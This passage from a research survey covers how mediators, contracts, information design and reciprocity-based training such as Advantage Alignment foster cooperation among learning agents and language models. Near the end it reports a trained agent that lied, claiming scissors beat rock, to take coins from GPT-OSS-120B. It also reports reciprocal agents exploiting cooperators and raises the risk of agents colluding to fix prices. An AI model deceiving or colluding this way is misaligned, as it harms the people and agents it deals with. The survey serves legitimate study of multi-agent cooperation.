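Trust is a further difficulty. Early in training the sender's messages are almost random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to make them informative. Neither can escape this equilibrium alone. Lin and colleagues tried to prevent it by allowing messages that describe the state instead of recommending an action, and by adapting the obedience constraint to them:

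C(σ, σ′) = Σₛ d(s)φ(σ | s, o) Σₐ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)]Wᴿ(s, a) ≥ 0,

where d(s) is how often state s occurs and Wᴿ is the receiver's expected return. In the situations where the sender sends σ, the receiver's response to σ must earn it at least as much as its response to any other message σ′ would. Whenever training finds a pair of messages that violates this, it adds λ∇C to the sender's update, which pushes C back towards zero. The designer sets the weight λ in advance.

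In the recommendation-letter game, learners trained without the constraint ended up with the company ignoring the letters and both sides earning nothing, whichever gradient the sender used. Adding the constraint led to the best outcome for the professor under both gradients. DIAL, a method designed for fully cooperative agents, trains the sender on feedback from the receiver's learning and produced honest letters.

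The signalling gradient mattered more in Reaching Goals, a game in which the receiver moves around a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 grid for 50 steps. At each step, the receiver loses reward according to its distance from a green apple, and the sender loses reward according to the receiver's distance from a red apple. The sender can see everything, but in the main tests the receiver can see only its own position. Lin and colleagues found that the signalling gradient was essential to the sender's success, and that the sender earned less when the receiver could see more.

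These experiments had only one sender and one receiver. Lin and colleagues describe a version with several receivers but didn't test it, so their results don't show that learned signals can get agents to cooperate with one another. Like MetaGrad, the method needs access to the influenced agent's policy during training. Lin and colleagues suggest training the sender with a stand-in receiver and then using it with other rational agents.

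### Who gains when the agent obeys

An obedience constraint guarantees only that following the advice is no worse for the agent than ignoring it, so the agent may gain nothing from the advice. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves money in the bank gains y < 1 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it isn't. Withdrawing gives 0. A regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals does best by advising the depositor to stay whenever the bank is solvent, and also in a fraction y of the cases where it is insolvent. With y = 0.9, the depositor is advised to withdraw from only one insolvent bank in ten and gains nothing on average, compared with 0.45 under full information.

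Agents with other sources of information are harder to steer. If the depositor also has a private signal that is right 82.5 per cent of the time, and the regulator can see it, the regulator must recommend withdrawal from about 67 per cent of insolvent banks instead of 10 per cent. In Zhang and Zhu's study, agents can choose among several sources, so the designer must first give them a reason to use its signal.

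An agent can also bargain for better information. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sender's advantage comes from committing to a scheme first, which leaves the receiver able only to accept or reject it. A company that expects many more recommendation letters could refuse to hire anyone until the professor becomes more honest. Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested their argument with OpenAI's o3 model in repeated persuasion games where either side could earn at most 2/3. A side that always made the proposals received 0.66 on average, whereas when the sides took turns, the one that made the accepted proposal received 0.49. Each average comes from 12 runs.

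The designer can also set a stricter constraint than obedience requires. In the 2023 experiments, raising the minimum value of the receiver's constraint above zero or increasing λ made the professor's letters more honest. The receiver gets this protection only if the designer wants to provide it.

Whether such influence respects an agent's choice depends partly on what one compares it with. The company is no worse off compared with having no letters, and it is free to reject every recommendation. If it knows the professor's scheme, it also knows that only about half the recommended students are strong, so the letters don't mislead it about the odds. On this view, the professor gives the company useful information and leaves it to decide.

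On the opposing view, the letters should be compared with honest ones, which would give the company 1/3. The professor withholds facts because they would change the company's decision. Zhang and Zhu note that researchers also call persuasion "belief manipulation", and that a designer could be an adversary spreading disinformation. The defence is weaker still when the receiver must learn from experience what the messages mean, as in Lin and colleagues' games, because it may act on them before learning how often they mislead.

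Giving agents advice in the game of Chicken is easier to defend. The designer hides from each agent only the other's recommendation, and both earn more on average than they would by choosing at random. Each could agree to the scheme in advance, knowing what the designer would hide and why. Whether such consent is enough depends on the definition of autonomy.

### Feedback for a language model that writes the agents' policies

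Information can also change the outcome when it goes to whoever programs the agents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model wrote a Python program to control ten agents, then rewrote it three times, each time after receiving test results. One version of the feedback gave only the average reward per agent. The other added figures for total reward per step, equality, how late in the episode agents were still collecting rewards, and how few agents had been knocked out by others. In both cases, the model was told to maximise reward per agent.

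In a version of Cleanup where cleaning reduces an agent's reward by 1, the extra figures raised total reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54 with Gemini and from −0.47 to 0.09 with Claude. Equality can be negative in this game because some agents lose reward overall. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only three runs per condition and the ranges overlapped. The extra figures made almost no difference in Gathering, where agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals with a beam.

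Gallego argues that the average reward in Cleanup can be low for opposite reasons. If too few agents clean, apples run out, and if too many clean, cleaning loses more reward than it adds. The extra figures help distinguish the two, because rewards stop early in the first case and are unequal in the second. A program written using only the average reward let just four of the ten agents ever clean, each at a fixed level of pollution, while one written using the extra figures assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. In Gathering, the average reward alone was enough to show which way to change the program.

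In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the feedback, prompts and helper functions that the policy-writing model received. Claude's objective was the agents' total reward in some runs and the return of the worst-off agent in others. The table gives averages for Cleanup, with two runs for each redesigned set-up.

| Policy writer | Objective of the redesign | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
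|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original set-up | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original set-up | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Opus added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs that targeted the worst-off agent's reward and in none of the four that targeted total reward. Three of these mechanisms rotated cleaning duty, and the fourth had all the agents switch between cleaning and harvesting together. Opus's own instructions contained no such rule. When the objective was total reward, some agents cleaned permanently, and the worst-off agent did worse than under the original set-up.

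Gallego interprets this as information design, because Opus chose what to reveal to the policy writer. But Opus also wrote rotation rules into the prompts, which is closer to giving instructions than supplying facts. More importantly, one program controlled all the agents, so none of them could refuse to clean when it would earn more by harvesting. As Gallego acknowledges, cooperation came from joint optimisation, not from an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The studies show that better feedback can help a developer who controls every agent, but they don't test whether independent agents would obey.

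## The case for agreements that agents may refuse

An agent with its own owner can refuse to cooperate, and will whenever refusing earns it more. One response is to offer such agents an arrangement worth accepting. The designer changes the rules under which the agents interact but not their goals, and each agent decides whether to take part. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde recommends this for platforms where agents from different providers trade and negotiate, because the pressure on each agent to perform well may override an instruction to give up reward for the common good.

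Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) argue in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that blending agents' rewards makes the setting more cooperative, but not the agents themselves. In their view, agents cooperate only when they act in their own interest and none could gain by deviating. A developer can set the reward of a self-driving car, for example, but not the interests of the people who use it.

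The two main kinds of arrangement are mediators, which act for the agents that delegate to them, and contracts, which make agents pay one another depending on what they do. Both must satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that no agent be worse off inside the scheme than outside it.

### Mediators that punish and mediators that only help

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calls the usual kind of mediator a punishing mediator. It maximises welfare if every agent delegates to it. If any do not, it uses the agents that did to minimise the rewards of those that didn't.

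In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, when only one agent delegates, the mediator punishes the other by defecting, which hurts the outsider most and is also the delegating agent's best action. In Chicken, however, the harshest response to a driver who goes straight is to crash. If one agent delegates and the other doesn't and goes straight, the delegating agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by swerving. Delegating is therefore risky until everyone does it, and agents that are still exploring rarely all delegate at once.

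McAleer and colleagues' alternative, the Pareto mediator, never punishes. Each agent submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator replaces their actions with the ones that solve

maximise Σᵢ uᵢ(s′), subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every delegating agent i,

where the sum covers the delegating agents, s is the set of actions that all the agents submitted, and s′ is the set they end up playing. Agents that stay out play what they submitted. The table shows the result when both agents delegate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

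| Submitted actions | Payoffs if played as submitted | Payoffs after mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The mediator can't improve the outcome when only one agent defects, because any change would lower the defector's payoff. Submitting "defect" is therefore still each agent's best choice, but when both agents submit it and delegate, the mediator has them cooperate. An agent that withdrew and defected would get 1 instead of 3.

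McAleer and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, delegating an action to the mediator weakly dominates taking the same action directly, meaning it is never worse and can be better. If the partner also delegates, the constraint protects both agents. But if the partner stays out, the mediator changes nothing, so two agents that both stay out and defect are still at an equilibrium.

The proof fails with three agents. Suppose each can put 1 unit into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 2/3 of its own unit, so without a mediator nobody contributes. If two agents delegate, the mediator has both contribute, and each gains 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. The third agent contributes nothing and gains 4/3, but it would gain only 1 if it joined and all three contributed. The mediator's constraint doesn't prevent this, because it compares each delegating agent's reward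 with what that agent would get if nobody delegated, not with what it could get by staying out while the others delegate.

### When the mediator has the agents' preferences wrong

McAleer and colleagues first compared the two mediators on games with random payoffs. The punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator with two agents and two actions, but fell further behind as the number of agents or actions grew. In a game where agents had to choose partners, the Pareto mediator's advantage grew with the size of the group, because agents acting alone had more trouble finding a match.

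A more realistic test used reviews from the website Yelp to simulate agents booking tables at 300 restaurants. Each restaurant had room for one to ten agents, and overbooking reduced everyone's expected reward there. When the Pareto mediator had access to the agents' preferences, it achieved almost the same welfare as a central planner that assigned every agent to a restaurant.

McAleer and colleagues then gave each agent private preferences that could outweigh the ones the mediator knew about. The central planner often sent agents to restaurants they didn't want. Agents could decline to delegate to the Pareto mediator, and welfare stayed well above the planner's and somewhat above the level with no mediator. The Pareto mediator's constraint, that no delegating agent ends up worse off, holds only if its estimates are right, so in this test the option to refuse protected agents better than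 the constraint did.

In another test, two reinforcement learners in Cleanup chose at the start of each episode whether to delegate to a mediator for the whole episode. With the Pareto mediator, both learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose well above their levels without a mediator. With the punishing mediator, the agents never learned to delegate. When one agent tried delegating, its partner had usually not delegated, and the resulting punishment left both with little reward.

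### Training a mediator that deters free-riding

The mediator in Cleanup used a policy trained in advance. Ivanov and colleagues instead train the mediator alongside the agents. Each agent can choose to commit, which means letting the mediator act for it. In a naive version, the mediator maximises the total reward of the agents that commit. This is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents learned to commit about 96 per cent of the time.

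In the three-agent game with the common pot, the naive mediator contributes whenever two agents commit, so the third does better to stay out. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints. Let C be the set of agents that have committed and Vᵢ(C) agent i's expected return. On average over the sets that form,

Vᵢ(C) ≥ Vᵢ(C without i) for each agent i in C, and

Vⱼ(C with j) ≥ Vⱼ(C) for each agent j outside C.

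The incentive-compatibility constraint makes committing worthwhile for agents in C, and the encouragement constraint stops agents outside C from gaining by free-riding. During training, the mediator gives extra weight to the reward of a committed agent that would do better outside C, and negative weight to the reward of an outside agent that would do worse inside. Each weight grows in magnitude as long as the corresponding constraint is violated.

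With three agents, the solution is for the mediator to contribute only three quarters of the time when two have committed. The outsider then gains 3/4 × 4/3 = 1 on average, the same as it would gain by joining. The trained mediator came close to this, contributing 77 per cent of the time with two committed agents and over 99 per cent with three. The table gives average rewards on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome.

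| Mediator | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Naive | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With both constraints | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The incentive-compatibility constraint matters when maximising welfare would mean sacrificing one agent's payoff. Ivanov and colleagues tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, but the second agent can give up its own payoff so that the first receives 5. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice, and the second agent refused to commit. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice about 40 per cent, and both agents nearly always committed. Total welfare was about 4.35, compared with 4 under mutual cooperation. The first agent received most of the benefit, and the second gained only slightly by committing.

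Agents also cooperate more when they commit for longer. In a version of the common-pot game with three agents and ten rounds, the constrained mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every round and 0.99 when they committed for the whole game. An agent that commits for longer can accept a loss in one round for a larger gain in another, but it can no longer leave when a round turns out badly.

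### Contracts between agents

A contract leaves each agent in control of its own actions but changes the rewards for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both agents agree that a defector pays its partner t. A lone defector then earns 4 − t and a lone cooperator earns t, while the payments cancel if both defect. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 4 − t and against a defector if t > 1, so any transfer above 1 makes cooperation dominant. Both agents have reason to sign, because signing leads to 3 each and refusing leads to 1 each. Once they cooperate, neither pays anything.

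Agents can agree to fines without a planner. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it. The transfers between agents always sum to zero, so no outside money is needed. An agent can also pay for help that brings the helper nothing directly. In Cleanup, for example, no agent would promise to clean the river for free, but one that harvests apples can gain by paying another to clean.

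Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare if one agent proposes the contracts, every agent can observe the whole game, and the available contracts are flexible enough. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. The proof uses a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan so heavily that no agent departs from it.

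The same proof shows that the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can add a signing fee of 2 to the fine for defecting. If the partner signs, both cooperate, and the proposer ends up with 5 and the partner with 1. The partner would also get 1 by refusing, so the contract satisfies the participation constraint even though the partner gains nothing by signing. Taking turns to propose is not a simple remedy, because an agent may behave badly early on to improve its position in a later negotiation, and the guarantee of maximum welfare fails. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, which may reduce welfare.

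Their learning agents chose much simpler contracts. The designers fixed what each contract would reward or penalise, and the agents settled only the amount. In Cleanup, the contract set a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, it set a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through.

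Agents that learned to play, propose contracts and accept them all at once succeeded in simple games but often failed in Harvest and Cleanup, probably because they were choosing contracts before they had learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then stopped changing how they played and learned which contracts to propose and accept. Groups of two, four and eight agents trained this way reached the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, they did at least as well as a single controller trained to act for everyone, except in two-agent Harvest, where there was little conflict to resolve.

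However, these experiments tested a weaker form of consent than the theorem requires. In the second stage of training, only two randomly chosen agents could accept or reject each proposal, which made learning easier but left five agents in a group of eight without a veto.

### Trading shares in one another's rewards

Agents can also align their interests by exchanging shares of their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equal split is more than enough to make cooperation dominant. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) asked whether learning agents would agree to such an exchange.

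Both agents learned to defect when they could decide afresh in every round whether to share rewards. Rewards were pooled only if both chose to share, so an agent that meant to defect declined. Agents did learn to cooperate when they traded shares in their rewards that they kept from one round to the next, although learning was slow and at first drifted towards mutual defection. This was probably because an agent could buy back its own shares only if its partner agreed, so a trade bound them both.

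Kölle and colleagues also tried this in two-agent Cleanup. Before each episode, each agent proposed what percentage of its own reward to keep. The higher figure applied to both, so either agent could refuse to share by proposing 100 per cent. The agents learned to divide the work between cleaning and harvesting, but it was unclear whether this division would last.

### Language models under four mechanisms

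Each of these studies tested one arrangement on agents built for it. *CoopEval* compared several arrangements on the same language models, which can read the rules of a new game and play it without further training. Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without extended reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, matched the models in every combination and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

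The four social dilemmas were:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and one-sided defection 3 and 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the lower player gets the lower number plus 2 and the higher player gets it minus 2. Each does best to go just below the other, which leads both down to 2.
- **Public goods:** three players choose whether to contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally.
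- **Trust:** one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. Players saw their partner's recent games in the basic version, and in the extended version they also saw the games of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

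The table gives average scores, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Basic reputation | 0.321 | Not calculated |
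| Extended reputation | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated under the new rules. No model learned during this process, so scores rose only because the mix of models changed. The simulation doesn't cover reputation, because partners changed too often to give each pair of models a payoff.

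All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that achieves the better outcome. Repetition and reputation both require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also requires the extended records. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as one in which everyone rejects every contract and defects.

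Tewolde suggests that the scores differ because some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a reputation system requires each model to interpret its partner's record. The models did this badly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation gave an agent little benefit.

Contracts' average lead over mediation comes mostly from the public goods game, where contracts scored about 0.88 and mediation 0.47 on the same 0-to-1 scale. In the other three games, the two were within 0.05 of each other. Repetition did best in the trust game. In Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues tested separately, the order almost reversed, with players averaging 4.96 out of 5 with basic reputation, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues tested only one or two versions of each mechanism,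 so they treat the ranking as a starting point.

Contracts also moved rewards between models, sometimes leaving a model that had accepted them worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages are very uncertain, with a margin of 0.62 on Claude's, but they show that the right to refuse protects an agent only if it can tell which agreements are bad for it.

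### Enforcement, collusion and the cost of refusing

A sceptic can object that binding agreements assume away the hardest part of cooperation. In Christoffersen and colleagues' simulations, an agent can't break a contract because the contract changes its reward directly. Independently owned agents would need a platform or court that could observe what each had done and collect what it owed. The payments must also be in something both sides value, which Tewolde and colleagues note is often impossible.

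*CoopEval* had the models vote on precise proposals, but agents that negotiate freely must also leave a record that an outsider can interpret. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies this problem by having language-model agents bargain over contracts that range from natural language to formal ones. If a contract is written as code, running it can settle a dispute, but only if the code has access to the relevant facts. A natural-language contract can cover more situations, but someone has to interpret it.

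Mediators avoid broken promises by taking the actions themselves. Ivanov and colleagues point out that an agent can't pretend to commit and then defect, but it must trust the mediator. In *CoopEval*, the models could read a mediator's full plan before delegating, which a commercial platform might not allow.

Another objection is that an agreement can benefit everyone who signs it at the expense of people who don't. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as two sellers setting prices, full cooperation means that both charge the maximum. Contracts raised the average payoff in this game from 2.19 to 4.13. Real sellers who made such an agreement would be fixing prices, which would harm their customers. The models saw only numbers, so the result doesn't show whether they would knowingly collude, but contracts would help them just as much if they did. Tewolde and colleagues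 acknowledge the danger and want future tests to examine who is harmed by cooperation.

The right to refuse may also protect an agent little if refusal is punished. Suppose one driver in Chicken always goes straight and earns 4 while the other swerves and earns 1. If the other driver delegates to a punishing mediator, the first can earn 3 by delegating too, or at most 1 by refusing. It will delegate, although it was better off before the mediator existed. The Pareto mediator would let it keep its 4, but welfare would stay at 5 instead of rising to 6.

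Whether the first driver joined voluntarily depends on what "outside the scheme" means in the participation constraint. The punishing mediator satisfies the constraint if an outsider's payoff is what it gets after everyone else has joined, but violates it if that payoff is what the outsider would get with no mediator. Ivanov and colleagues' constrained mediator does better under the second definition. It reduces a free-rider's gain in the three-agent common-pot game from 4/3 to 1, but that agent would have gained nothing without a mediator.

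## The case for agents that learn reciprocity, and what happens to unconditional cooperators

Fines, contracts and shared goals affect only the agents a designer can reach. On an open platform, those agents may meet an outside agent that is not bound by these measures and cares only about its own reward. An agent trained to value everyone's reward does badly against such an outsider because it cooperates even with a partner that always defects.

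Researchers who favour reciprocity therefore want agents to cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, a partner that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 4 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. It gains 1 in the first of these rounds and loses 3 in the second, so defecting benefits it only if its discount factor is below 1/3. Above that, even a selfish partner does best by cooperating, although nobody has changed its rewards.

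In *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018) showed early on what happens without reciprocity. They simulated markets with 10, 50 or 100 producers, in which overproduction hurt everyone. Some agents could give away part of their reward, which the simulation divided equally among all the others. Total reward rose with the number of sharing agents, but the agents that kept everything earned more than those that shared. The agents had no memory and couldn't choose who received their gifts, so they couldn't exclude those that gave nothing back.

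### Language models trained on their own reward or on everyone's

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied the same problem in language models that play for ten rounds against one partner. One of their three games was a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt called the actions A and B so that the models wouldn't simply recall what they had read about the game.

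In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players see all the values. They claim items simultaneously, and if the claims exceed the supply, each player receives a share in proportion to its claim. A player can therefore gain in the short run by claiming everything, including items that its partner values more.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send each other one message and then make their claims. Before the next round, each learns the other's hand and claim, so a lie can have consequences.

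Players in Trust-and-Split earn the most together when they are honest and let the one with the winning hand take all the coins. That player earns 100 and the other nothing, but each has the winning hand about half the time, so each averages 50 per round. If both always claim all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, and the average falls to 27.5.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with each model playing against itself to increase its own reward. All of them ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative but lost this tendency during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then claimed every coin.

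Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained instead on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But they earned 17.5 against agents trained on their own reward, who earned 50.6.

The cooperators did worse than their goal alone would explain. An agent that claimed all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand would average at least 25, even against a partner that always claimed everything. The trained cooperators must often have claimed fewer than ten when they valued the coins more. They had trained only with partners that shared their goal, so they had never needed to defend a claim.

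### Learning that anticipates a partner's learning

Reciprocity benefits an agent mainly by changing what its partner does later, so an agent that treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment has trouble learning it. Opponent shaping addresses this by taking into account how an agent's behaviour affects what other agents learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with LOLA, which Baumann and colleagues adapted for their planner.

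Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the policy parameters of an agent and its partner, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its return after its partner's next learning step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here η is the partner's step size and ∇₂ is the derivative with respect to the partner's parameters. The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, so the agent can change its own policy to make the partner learn something that benefits the agent.

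An agent can't get its partner to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns the partner 1 more point whatever the agent does. In a repeated game, the agent can make cooperation profitable for its partner by responding to the partner's earlier moves. Two LOLA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated game, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting.

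LOLA has two drawbacks for open systems. First, it assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent updates as if it can shape its partner without having to adapt in return. Second, LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them from the partner's behaviour. Computation is a further problem for language models, because it grows with the square of the number of parameters.

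### How Advantage Alignment produces tit-for-tat

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much more an agent can expect to earn after taking it than it expected beforehand. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

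A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at the same moment, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum covers the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting for more. If the agent has been doing better than expected, the sum is positive, and the agent learns to favour actions that help its partner. If it has been doing worse than expected, the sum is negative, and it learns to favour actions that hurt its partner.

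The formula comes from assuming that the partner tends to choose actions with high expected returns. Those returns depend partly on how the agent responds, so the agent can influence its partner's choices by changing its own policy. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages.

A simplified calculation shows how this leads to tit-for-tat. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate half the time, so each expects a reward of 2 per round. Counting only the current round's rewards, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the previous round changes the value of cooperating as follows.

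| Previous round | Agent's advantage in that round | Adjusted advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.7 |
| Only the agent defected | +2 | +1.9 |
| Only the partner defected | −2 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.7 |

Without the extra term, the last column would be −0.5 in every row and the agent would learn to defect. With it, the agent learns to cooperate after its partner cooperates and to defect after its partner defects. Duque and colleagues' trained agents behaved in much the same way in the repeated game. In the Coin Game, where agents can take a partner's coins, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors didn't exploit them.

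Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength because the method doesn't disturb agents that have already reached a stable outcome. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the extra term can't help agents that have settled there. For groups of more than two, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sums the extra term over all the other agents.

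### What reciprocal language models earned

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B and trained it eight times on each game. The table compares the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the resulting agents, agents trained on summed rewards, and agents trained on their own rewards.

| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
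|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Greedy agents still earned slightly more than their reciprocal partners, 30.0 to 26.2. One reason is that an agent that starts by cooperating loses some reward before it can retaliate. But the reciprocal agents did nearly as well as greedy agents do against each other, and their greedy partners earned much less than the 41.6 that reciprocal agents earned together.

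This gives a selfish partner a reason to change. To test this, Piche and colleagues froze the reciprocal agents and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers trained a new agent in the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, it learned to exploit the model. In some rounds the agent claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and gave up coins that it valued more. A new agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, although the researchers could afford only one run.

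The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm. Reciprocal agents earned 109.8 with each other, while greedy pairs earned 82.5 each. Against constant defectors, reciprocal agents earned 82.0 and the defectors earned 86.5. But unconditional cooperators earned 68.3 against constant defectors, who earned 141.7.

However, the reciprocal agents took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 against unconditional cooperators, which earned 102.7. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on summed rewards earned about 13 less with a reciprocal partner than with each other. An agent that cooperates for selfish reasons has no reason to avoid exploiting a partner that will cooperate anyway. A company that trained some of its agents for reciprocity and others for a shared goal could therefore find the first group exploiting the second.

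The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, and the averages in the table include them. If those two runs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. The weight β also had to be chosen carefully, because agents became greedy if it was too small and could increase the extra term by making their own advantages negative if it was too large.

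Without the extra term, agents became greedy in every run, so the other changes to training don't explain the cooperation on their own. One of those changes was still needed in Split No-Comm, where agents became greedy unless they also practised against older versions of themselves. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two splitting games, where it is harder to tell what counts as cooperation.

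Training with Advantage Alignment is partly central, although the method is often presented as an alternative to central control. The update for one agent contains its partner's advantage, so whoever runs the training must know both agents' rewards. This was easy in Piche and colleagues' experiments because one team trained both players. After training, an agent needs only what it can observe in the game, so it can play with partners whose rewards it never sees.

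### Shapers that exploit a learning partner

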